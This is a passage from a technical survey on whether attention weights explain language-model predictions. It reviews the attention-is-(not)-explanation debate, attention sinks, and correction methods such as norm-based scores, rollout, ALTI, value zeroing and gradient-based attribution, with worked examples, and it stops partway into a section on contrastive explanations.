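By 2019, attention heatmaps were common in papers on text classification too. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In their main model, a recurrent encoder produced one vector per word, a single attention layer took a weighted average of the vectors, and a linear layer turned that into a prediction. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

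For the first test, they ranked the words of each input by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention correlated with gradients at about 0.44 and with leave-one-out at 0.34. On a question-answering task that required two supporting facts, both correlations were about zero. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed more closely with each other than either did with attention.

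The recurrent encoder seems to be largely responsible for the lower correlation between attention weights and gradients. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with one that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so without an encoder that mixes words, the gradient for a word is its attention weight times a factor for that word. In a recurrent encoder, a word also affects the vectors at other positions, so its gradient also depends on the attention weights at those positions.

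For the second test, they changed the attention weights in trained models. They shuffled the weights 100 times per input, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01.

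The arithmetic of the model makes this less mysterious. If $\theta$ is the weight vector of the final linear layer, the logit is

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

Each position has its own score $\theta \cdot h_t$, and the logit is a weighted average of these scores. If the encoder has spread the evidence so widely that every position scores between −4.7 and −4.5, any set of attention weights gives a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. Moving the weights did change some predictions, such as those for patients whom the model classed as diabetic from their hospital notes, probably because only a few words in the notes indicated diabetes.

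Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the importance of the vectors the attention layer averages, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and ran the final layer again. Their classifiers chose among five or ten classes, and some averaged word vectors into sentence vectors and then sentence vectors into a document vector.

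In these models, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight left the decision unchanged in 86 to 91% of documents, depending on the dataset. Still, removing that sentence changed the decision more often than removing a random one. In 8 to 12% of documents, removing it changed the decision when removing a random sentence did not, and the opposite happened in only 1 to 3%.

Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of a ranking down until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight did better. For every model with an encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. They often had to remove a large share of the positions when the model had a recurrent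 encoder over all the words. Far fewer removals were enough in models with no encoder, where attention did about as well as gradients or better.

### Weights that a model could have learned

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each input while freezing the rest of the network, so no trained attention layer had produced them. The average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, and a search that can adjust 179 weights to keep one output number fixed will nearly always succeed. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention offers one of several possible explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

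"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all, by training versions with equal weights on every position. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, dropped from 0.775 to 0.706. On a news task it barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the news model's weights proves little. Across eight models trained from different random starting values, the weights for patients without diabetes varied a lot, even though nobody was trying to change them.

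Their main experiment trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights. For each input it minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. The first term measures how far apart their predictions are, the second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Such models exist, though for the same change in predictions, their attention weights could not be pushed as far from the original's as in Jain and Wallace's search.

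Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the new weights were useful. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and averages the word representations using weights supplied from outside the network. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
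| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights pick out informative words, since they worked better than the weights the simple network learned on its own. The adversarial weights mostly did poorly, except on the anaemia dataset.

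This is good evidence that ordinary training does not produce arbitrary weights. It is weaker evidence that the weights are faithful, because words that help a different network are not necessarily the ones the original model relied on. The adversarial model's results give the critics some support. On full film reviews, its predictions had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original model's 0.902, yet its weights were worse guides for the other network than equal weights. A model can therefore predict well and still have a misleading heatmap. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

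### From one attention layer to thousands

These experiments used classifiers with one or two attention layers, mostly on top of recurrent encoders. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) makes the same observation about the whole debate. The correlations and percentages above therefore can't be carried over to a Transformer that writes text. The decision-flip test can't be carried over directly either. Serrano and Smith point out that when a model chooses from a vocabulary of outputs, almost any change might flip the choice.

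The same algebra applies within a single transformer head, whose output is a weighted average of value vectors. Weight can therefore move between positions with similar value vectors without changing the output much. A weight on a position is also still not a weight on the word there, because after the first layer each position's vector already contains information from other positions. Transformers add the problem of how to combine the weights from different heads. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of 128 heads, which makes 16,128 separate weights for each pair of positions.

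Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived exactly how attention relates to other explanations in a small model. It is a classifier with one layer of Transformer-style attention, followed by a linear layer. With a single head, its output is $f = w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, where $w$ is the weight vector of the linear layer. Each token's embedding $e_t$ gives a value vector $v_t = W_v e_t$ and a key $W_k e_t$, and $q$ is the query of a special classification token. The gradient is

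$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t \left[\, W_v^\top w + \frac{w \cdot (v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_k^\top q \right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value vector. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the token gets, which matters only if its value vector differs from the average $\bar v$ in a way that changes the linear layer's output. The attention weight multiplies both terms, so the gradient and the attention weight tend to rise and fall together in this model. But the gradient also depends on $w$, unlike the attention weight.

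They did the same for LIME, a perturbation method. LIME replaces random sets of words with an unknown-word token, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them, whose coefficients are the scores. For long documents without repeated words, the score of token $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\; w \cdot \left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_t^{\text{unk}} v_t^{\text{unk}}\right)$$

where "unk" marks the values for an unknown-word token in the same position.

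Suppose "plot" has an attention weight of 0.5 and $w \cdot v_t = 0.2$, while "dull" has a weight of 0.1 and $w \cdot v_t = -3$. Going by attention weights, "plot" is five times as important as "dull". But if the unknown-word token contributes nothing, the LIME scores are 0.15 for "plot" and −0.45 for "dull", which makes "dull" three times as important as "plot" and shows that it counts against a positive verdict. Attention weights cannot show the direction of a token's effect because they are never negative.

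Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbation give more useful explanations than attention alone. Their proofs cover one layer without skip connections. They also trained a six-layer classifier and, on one negative film review, compared LIME scores with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, but rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. A single document is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the theory that attention can partly track the size of a token's contribution but not its direction.

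### Attention sinks

In the attention heatmap of a large language model, most of the weight often goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call a position like this an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 77% of heads in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B give the first token an average weight above 0.3. With random tokens as input, the shares were still 70%, 90% and 91%, so the meaning of the text can't be the main cause.

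The softmax seems to be much of the reason sinks form. A head's weights must add up to 1, so even when no position has useful information, the head must still put that weight somewhere. Sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters that Gu and colleagues trained without this constraint. The first position is a convenient place for the excess weight because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later position can attend to it, but it can never receive information from any of them.

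Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that marks the start of the text. The start token's value vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head adds almost nothing until it finds an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks, tokens like the start token that receive high weight but contribute little, protect the model from mixing information across tokens too much. In Llama 3.1, heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on the start token make up 46% of heads in the 8B model and 78% in the 405B model.

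A raw heatmap is badly misleading here. If a head puts 0.80 of its weight on a start token with a value vector of length 0.1, and 0.15 on "milk" with a value vector of length 4, the contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.60. The heatmap makes the start token look over five times as important as "milk", when it contributed less than a seventh as much. (Some methods correct for this by multiplying each weight by the size of its value vector.)

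Deleting the first column and rescaling the rest can exaggerate small weights. If the sink had 0.98 of the weight, rescaling multiplies the remaining 0.02 by fifty, even though the head was doing almost nothing. Sinks can also form elsewhere. Gu and colleagues cite findings of sinks on other words with little meaning. In diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks that move around and are often on mask tokens or white space.

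The start token still matters to the model. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a start token always present, then removed the token. The model's average loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130 (geometric average). Occlusion would therefore give the start token a very high score, even though it can't contain any information about the prompt. Models trained without a start token use the first ordinary token as the sink, so the first word of a prompt can get high scores just for being first. A sink at a later position can hold real content because it receives information from earlier tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis which found that, in models that process images and text, the sink encodes global information that affects the output.

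### Attention in current language models

*Order in the Court* (2021) repeats Bastings and Filippova's question of why we should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist. One answer is that attention takes less computation, since saliency needs a separate backward pass for every generated token and attention needs none.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) start from the finding that averaging attention weights over all heads is unreliable. Their method, AT2, treats each head's weights as a separate feature and learns from ablations how to combine them into a score for each earlier token. It performs about as well as methods that need many ablations for every explanation, while using far less compute. So a language model's attention weights contain a good deal of information about which tokens mattered, but AT2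 had to learn from ablations which heads to use.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates how little an average over heads can reveal. The study instructed a model not to use a particular word and compared the times it obeyed with the times it used the word anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, the words "Do not" received 0.006 of the attention whether the model obeyed or not. The forbidden word itself received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The paper calls attention weights a routing signal rather than a direct indicator of what information the model uses. A few decisive heads could still have behaved differently without noticeably changing the average.

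The critics have shown that a large attention weight does not prove that a token caused the output. Their opponents have shown that the weights in an ordinarily trained model are not arbitrary, and that finding other weights that give the same prediction does not rule out the model's own weights as an explanation. Both sides could probably accept the procedure in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025). Its model predicts which laws apply to a court case and highlights the sentences with the most attention. The researchers then remove those sentences and check whether the prediction changes. If it does, the removal shows that the sentences mattered. The attention weights only narrow down which sentences to test.

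## How can attention scores be corrected for what the model does with them?

An attention weight does not reflect the size of the copied vector, the other tokens that earlier layers have mixed into that vector, or whether the copied material makes the predicted token more or less likely. Researchers have found corrections for each of these, and later methods mostly build on earlier ones.

### The size of what is copied

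Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replace the weight with the length of the vector that the head actually adds. If $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of position $j$ after multiplication by $W_O$, then the score is

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 therefore scores 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 scores 0.4.

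Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token at the end of each paragraph got very large weights but contributed little, because its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69). This fits the idea that heads attend to the separator when they have no useful information to collect, as with attention sinks. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words, which a heatmap of weights can't show. Rarer words had longer vectors (correlation 0.75), but the weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06).

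The same paper found that in translation models, a high score in an early layer can relate to the word just generated instead of the word being predicted. For example, when a German-to-English system had just generated "a" and was about to generate "student", its early layers attended to *ein* and its later layers to *Schüler*.

For a layer with several heads, each head's vector for a token has to be added to the others before measuring the length. If one head copies $(2, 0)$ from a token and another copies $(-2, 0)$ from the same token, the vectors cancel and the token contributes nothing, even though the separate lengths add up to 4.

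Norm-based analysis covers a single attention block. It leaves out the residual stream and the feedforward network, and it can't show whether a long vector helped or hindered the prediction.

### Following the mixture through the layers

In the upper layers, a position's vector mixes information from many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and found that its attention was nearly uniform above the third layer. Above that layer, every position may carry similar information, so it hardly matters which one a head attends to. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input tokens.

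Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. A layer adds the result of attention to the vector already there, so its update is roughly $(W + I)$ times the old vectors, where $W$ is the matrix of attention weights averaged over heads and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual path. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

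$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the top layer down to the bottom one gives each input token's share in each final vector.

Take a decoder-only model with two layers that has read "cold milk". "Cold" can attend only to itself. In the first layer, "milk" gives a weight of 0.8 to "cold" and 0.2 to itself. In the second, it gives 0.4 to "cold" and 0.6 to itself. With the residual path included, the matrices and their product are

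$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.52 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row describes the final vector at "milk". "Cold" gets $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. The top layer's weights alone would give it 0.4.

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. The score of an input token is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final vector without exceeding any capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. Between the final vector at "milk" and the input "cold", one path carries 0.2 and the other 0.4, for a total of 0.6. The only path to the input "milk" also carries 0.6, so the two scores are equal. They don't add up to 1 because the method computes each one separately. Abnar and Zuidema likewise saw that flow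 tends to spread scores over a set of tokens, while rollout is more focused.

In one sentence that the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Replacing it with a singular noun flipped the prediction, so the model seems to have relied on it. Across 2,000 sentences, both methods agreed with occlusion much better than the top layer's raw attention weights did. On a pre-trained sentiment classifier, however, all three were nearly unrelated to gradients.

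Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation needed for flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the input length multiplies it by 16, compared with four for rollout.

A more serious problem for text generation is that both methods favour early tokens. In the example, "milk" passes some of its share to "cold" in every layer, and "cold" can never pass any back. If a model had 32 layers like the second one, the share of "milk" in its own final vector would be $0.8^{32}$, or less than 0.1%, regardless of what the words meant. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction on attention, and advise correcting for how many positions can see each token before using either method on a decoder.

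Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual path matter equally in every layer, which need not be true. It ignores the feedforward networks and the size of the value vectors. Its scores are the same whichever next token we want to explain.

### Measuring each share by distance

ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, keeps the matrix multiplication and improves the numbers that go into it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from an exact way of writing an attention block's output $y_i$ as a sum:

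$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \text{constants}$$

Each $T_i(x_j)$ is the contribution of position $j$ to position $i$, summed over all heads. When $j = i$, it includes the residual vector, so we don't need to assume that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Normalisation can be applied to each term of the sum separately because its divisor is known once the model has run.

Kobayashi and colleagues had scored these vectors by length. ALTI instead uses the distance between each vector and the total. It measures distance by adding up the absolute differences in each coordinate, partly because a few coordinates in these models have huge values that would dominate if they were squared. Position $j$'s share is

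$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

Suppose three positions supply the vectors in this table. Their total is $(4, 2)$, whose absolute values add up to 6.

| Position | Vector | Length | Distance from the total | 6 minus distance, or 0 | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
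| A | (4, 3) | 5.00 | 1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |
| C | (−1, −2) | 2.24 | 9 | 0 | 0.00 |

Measured by vector length, C matters more than B, but ALTI gives C a share of 0 because its vector points away from the result. This is better for showing what the output is made of, but C did affect the total, which would have been $(5, 4)$ without it. A share of 0 can therefore mean either that a position was irrelevant or that it pulled in the opposite direction.

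ALTI then multiplies the matrices of shares across layers, as rollout does. It still omits the feedforward networks. Ferrando and colleagues also point out that it stops before the part of the model that selects an output, so it can't score the input tokens separately for each possible output.

### Source and prefix in a translation model

Rollout and ALTI don't account for the second attention block in an encoder-decoder model's decoder, which brings in the source text. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) extended ALTI to include this block in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, and called the new method ALTI+. In each decoder layer, ALTI+ calculates how much of the block's output comes from each of the encoder's output vectors and how much comes from the residual vector. All the information about the prefix comes through the residual vector, so ALTI+ divides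 that vector's share among the prefix tokens. If the residual vector has a share of 0.4 and *Die* contributed three quarters of that vector, *Die* gets 0.3.

The encoder's output vectors are mixtures too. In a six-layer German-to-English model, an average of only 41% of each one came from the source token at the same position. ALTI+ therefore multiplies the source shares by the ALTI matrix for the whole encoder, and then combines the decoder layers:

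$$R_l = C_l^{\text{prefix}}\, R_{l-1} + C_l^{\text{encoder}}\, C^{\text{enc}}$$

Here $R_l$ holds the source tokens' shares after decoder layer $l$. The first term is source information that reached earlier positions and comes through the prefix, and the second is source information that comes to the layer directly from the encoder.

Because the method's scores for the source and the prefix can be compared, it is useful for studying hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source. When Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix, the source's total share dropped sharply. In a multilingual model, the source's share was also much lower for translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. They suspect that the model makes less use of the source when the prefix is in a language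 with little training data, though they say this needs more research.

Attention to the end-of-sentence token rose and fell with the share of the residual vector in almost every layer. The decoder appears to attend to that token to bypass the source when the prefix is enough to predict the next token. In a heatmap, this makes it look as if the decoder relies heavily on the end of the source sentence.

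ALTI+ has the same limitations as ALTI. A source share of 0.6 describes the decoder's final vector, so it would be the same for every word in the vocabulary.

### From shares to logits

ALTI-Logit makes the scores depend on the predicted token. The logit of token $w$ is the product of the last position's final vector and $U_w$, the column of the unembedding matrix for $w$. The final vector is a sum of everything the layers added, so Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, can split the logit into the same pieces. With the constants left out, it is

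$$\text{logit}_w = x^{(0)} U_w + \sum_l \sum_j T^{\,l}(x_j)\, U_w + \sum_l o^{\,l}\, U_w$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the last position's embedding, $T^l(x_j)$ is what the attention block in layer $l$ takes from position $j$, and $o^l$ is the output of that layer's feedforward network. Each term in the middle sum is a number of logits, positive or negative, supplied by one position in one layer.

Those positions are already mixtures, so the method uses ALTI to pass the logits on to the input tokens. In an example from the paper, a model has read "Once upon a" and predicts "time". In one layer, the position of "upon" supplies 10 logits and the position of "a" supplies 4. According to ALTI, the token "upon" makes up half of the vector at its own position and a quarter of the vector at the next. Its score for that layer is

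$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

Without the tracing step, it would have been 10. Adding the token's scores across layers gives its final score. Subtracting its score for a foil, an alternative output, shows how much more the token contributed to "time" than to the foil.

The tracing step assumes that a position's effect on the logit divides in the same proportions as its vector. But the half of the vector that came from "upon" might account for all 10 logits of that effect, or none.

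The feedforward terms stay separate, so the token scores don't add up to the logit and can leave out some of a token's influence. Ferrando and colleagues found a feedforward neuron in GPT-2 that raises the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that". In "William described this", for example, it raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies". The neuron presumably responds to "this", but its contribution is attributed to the feedforward network rather than to "this".

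ALTI-Logit also takes the attention weights as given. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, which extends the method to Llama models, describes both the weights and the normalisation divisor as constants. If the word "she" causes a head to attend to an earlier name and copy it, the method credits the name but gives "she" no credit for directing the attention.

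### Running a layer without one token's value

Value zeroing, from Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, includes the feedforward network by running it. To score how much position $j$ contributes to position $i$ in one layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally and keep the layer's output vector at position $i$.
2. Go back to the input of that layer and set the value vector of position $j$ to zero in every head. Leave the attention weights as they were.
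3. Run the rest of the layer, including the residual path, normalisation and the feedforward network, to get an altered output vector at $i$.
4. Compute the cosine distance between the two output vectors, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.
5. Repeat for every $j$, and divide the distances for each $i$ by their sum.

Suppose the normal output is $(3, 4)$. Zeroing "cold" changes it to $(4, 3)$, a cosine distance of 0.04, and zeroing "milk" changes it to $(5, 0)$, a distance of 0.4. If these are the only two tokens, dividing each distance by their sum gives scores of 0.09 for "cold" and 0.91 for "milk". As with rollout, multiplying the matrices of successive layers extends the scores to the whole model.

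Unlike deleting a word, this leaves no gap in the sentence, and the other tokens keep their positions and attention weights. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) says the method is reliable mainly because it uses the output of the complete layer, and adapts it to speech models.

Zeroing value vectors still misses some of a token's influence. It leaves the residual path unchanged, so a token's score for its own position covers only what it copies from itself through attention. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the score also omits the token's effect on how much attention it or other tokens receive. If two tokens supply the same information, zeroing either may change little, as in occlusion. The cosine distance measures how much a vector's direction changed, but not whether the change favoured the predicted token.

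The method requires one partial run of the model per token and layer. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measured 45 seconds per film review on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.3 seconds for reading off attention weights.

### Attention multiplied by gradients

A gradient can supply the missing link to the predicted token without any reruns. Let a head's output be $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the target logit $z$ with respect to $o$. By the chain rule, the slope of the logit with respect to one attention weight is $g \cdot v_j$. Multiplying it by the weight gives

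$$\alpha_j \frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha_j} = g \cdot (\alpha_j v_j)$$

The vector $\alpha_j v_j$ is the head's contribution from position $j$. Kobayashi and colleagues apply $W_O$ to this vector and take the length of the result, whereas the dot product with $g$ measures how far the vector points in a direction that raises the logit. If $g = (2, -1)$, a contribution of $(0.3, 0)$ scores 0.6, while a longer one of $(0, 0.5)$ scores −0.5.

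Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combine the gradient of each attention weight with a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation. They drop the negative results, then chain the layers together as rollout does. The resulting scores are specific to one output class but omit tokens that counted against that class.

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan first released in January 2026, adapts a method for image-and-text models to decoder-only language models. At each generation step, it takes the gradient of the chosen token's logit with respect to the attention output at the last position. In each selected layer, the score of token $i$ is

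$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $w_c$ is the gradient for entry $c$ of the attention output, $v_{ic}$ is the same entry of the token's value vector, and $\lambda_i$ stands in for the attention weight. The method adds up the scores from the selected layers and rescales them.

If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight itself, the sum would be the attention-times-gradient product above. Huang and Chan replace it because the softmax produces very uneven weights. They take the raw query-key scores and rescale them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. For raw scores of 8, 6 and 0, the softmax gives 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, but the rescaled values are 1, 0.75 and 0. The purpose is to reveal tokens that resemble the one the model attended to and probably hold similar information. But this credits the second token with three quarters of the top value when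 the head gave it only 0.12. The result is partly a map of what the model could have used. (In Huang and Chan's deletion tests, the ordinary weights did somewhat better on Llama and about equally well on Mistral.)

Grad-ELLM treats each layer's positions as if they still represented the original tokens, so it skips the tracing that rollout and ALTI were designed to do. Its derivation writes a layer's output as the input plus the attention output and omits the feedforward network. Gradients that pass through later layers can reflect the feedforward networks there, but the method doesn't divide what those networks add among the tokens. It sets negative scores to 0, as the method of Chefer and colleagues does. The user also chooses the number of layers. Huang and Chan tried five settings from 1 to 32 and kept the one that scored best for each dataset and model, which gives their method some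 advantage over the compared methods, which mostly ran with default settings.

### Sending the target backwards

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) assigns credit through the feedforward networks and through the choice of where to attend. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start with the unembedding vector of the predicted token, which is the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. The method sends this vector down through the layers. At each one, it works out which direction in the layer's input would have had the same effect:

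$$t_{\text{mid}} = t + g_{\text{FFN}}(t), \qquad t_{\text{new}} = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{attn}}(t_{\text{mid}})$$

The plain $t$ in each step is the residual path, which passes the direction down unchanged. The $g$ terms add what passes through the feedforward network and the attention block. After the bottom layer, each token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction that reaches its position. The procedure takes one forward and one backward pass.

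In recent models, each feedforward neuron multiplies a gate by a content value. Suppose the gate is 3, the content is 4, and the neuron adds their product, 12, to the logit. Freezing either factor attributes all 12 to the other, so counting both would give 24. LTP follows both paths and gives each a weight of one half, for a total of 12. AttnLRP splits products the same way.

An attention head has three paths. The value path treats the attention weights as fixed, as ALTI-Logit does. The query and key paths give credit to the tokens that determined those weights. The credit for the match between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on

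$$\delta_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar v_i) \cdot \lambda$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors and $\lambda$ is the target direction translated into the head's own coordinates. Attracting attention earns credit only if the token's value vector favours the target more than the average does. By default, the value path gets a weight of one half, and the query and key paths a quarter each.

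When attention is saturated, $\delta_{ij}$ is close to 0, so the query and key paths fail just as ordinary gradients do. Jantsch and colleagues also warn that the method may be less faithful where components interact strongly, since it replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation.

The softmax approximation loses about 2.3% of the logit per layer. On 200 factual sentences, the gap between the token scores and the logit averaged 73% of the logit's size, compared with 101% for Input × Gradient. The scores are therefore better for ranking tokens than for measuring how much each one contributed to the logit.

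The path weights are also a design choice, and the best setting depends on what is being scored. Results were best with 50 to 70% of the weight on the content paths for input tokens, and about 20% for attention heads and neurons. Jantsch and colleagues chose an even split as a compromise.

Finally, LTP explains only the predicted token's logit, so it misses input tokens that help the prediction by lowering another token's logit. Suppose the predicted token and the only other likely token both have a logit of 5, and one word in the prompt lowers the other token's logit to 3. The predicted token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, but the word scores 0 because the predicted token's logit hasn't changed.

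## Which output quantity should be explained, and against which alternative?

Before computing any gradient or removing any token, an analyst has to choose a target function. For a generated token, the usual choices are its logit, its probability and its log probability. The same method can rank the input tokens differently for each.

### One prediction, several targets

Suppose a model is given "The dog is" and has only three possible next tokens. Assume that each input token adds a fixed amount to each logit.

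| Input token | "barking" | "sleeping" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Logit** | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| **Probability** | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |

The next table shows the occlusion scores for "barking" with five different targets. In the last two columns, the target is the difference between two logits.

| Input token | Logit | Log-probability | Probability | Logit minus "sleeping" | Logit minus "of" |
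|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 2 | 2 |
| is | 3 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0 | 3 |

"The" raises all three logits by 1. This multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels, so "The" doesn't change the probabilities. Attributing the logit still gives "The" a score of 1. It also ranks "is" above "dog", although "is" raises the logits of both verbs equally and only "dog" raises the logit of "barking" more than that of "sleeping".

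The gradients show where the differences come from. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $y$ is the generated token, then

$$\nabla \log P(y) = \sum_v P(v)\,\big(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_v\big), \qquad \nabla P(y) = P(y)\,\nabla \log P(y)$$

The log-probability compares $y$ with every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely each one is, so an effect common to all logits cancels out. But when $y$ has a probability of 0.99, the other tokens have a combined weight of only 0.01, and the gradient nearly vanishes. This is another case of saturation, here in the final softmax, and the plain logit avoids it.

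For a single generated token $y$, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $P(y)$, which is the same for every input token. Saliency and Input × Gradient therefore rank the input tokens identically under both. Integrated Gradients can rank them differently, because $P(y)$ changes along the path from the baseline to the input. The log-probability gives more weight to the part of the path where $y$ is unlikely.

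Nguyen measured the disagreement for Integrated Gradients on the same 120 trivia questions as before. The correlation between rankings of the prompt tokens, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.57 for the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and the probability, and 0.47 for the probability and the log-probability. The rankings shared between 43% and 60% of their top five tokens. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. The model sends each token through a few of its many feedforward blocks, and because the choice of blocks changes abruptly along the integration path, the scores don't add up to the change in output.

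Current work has no standard choice of output quantity. Inseq explains the probability by default. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens in the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* applies Integrated Gradients to the answer's logit but occlusion to the model's confidence in the answer. When those two methods disagree, the difference in targets could be the reason as much as the difference in methods.

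### Explaining a choice between two tokens

Often the real question is why the model wrote one word and not another. A contrastive explanation answers it by naming a foil $f$, the alternative token, and explaining the difference between the two logits. This difference has a convenient property:

$$z_y - z_f = \log \frac{P(y)}{P(f)}$$

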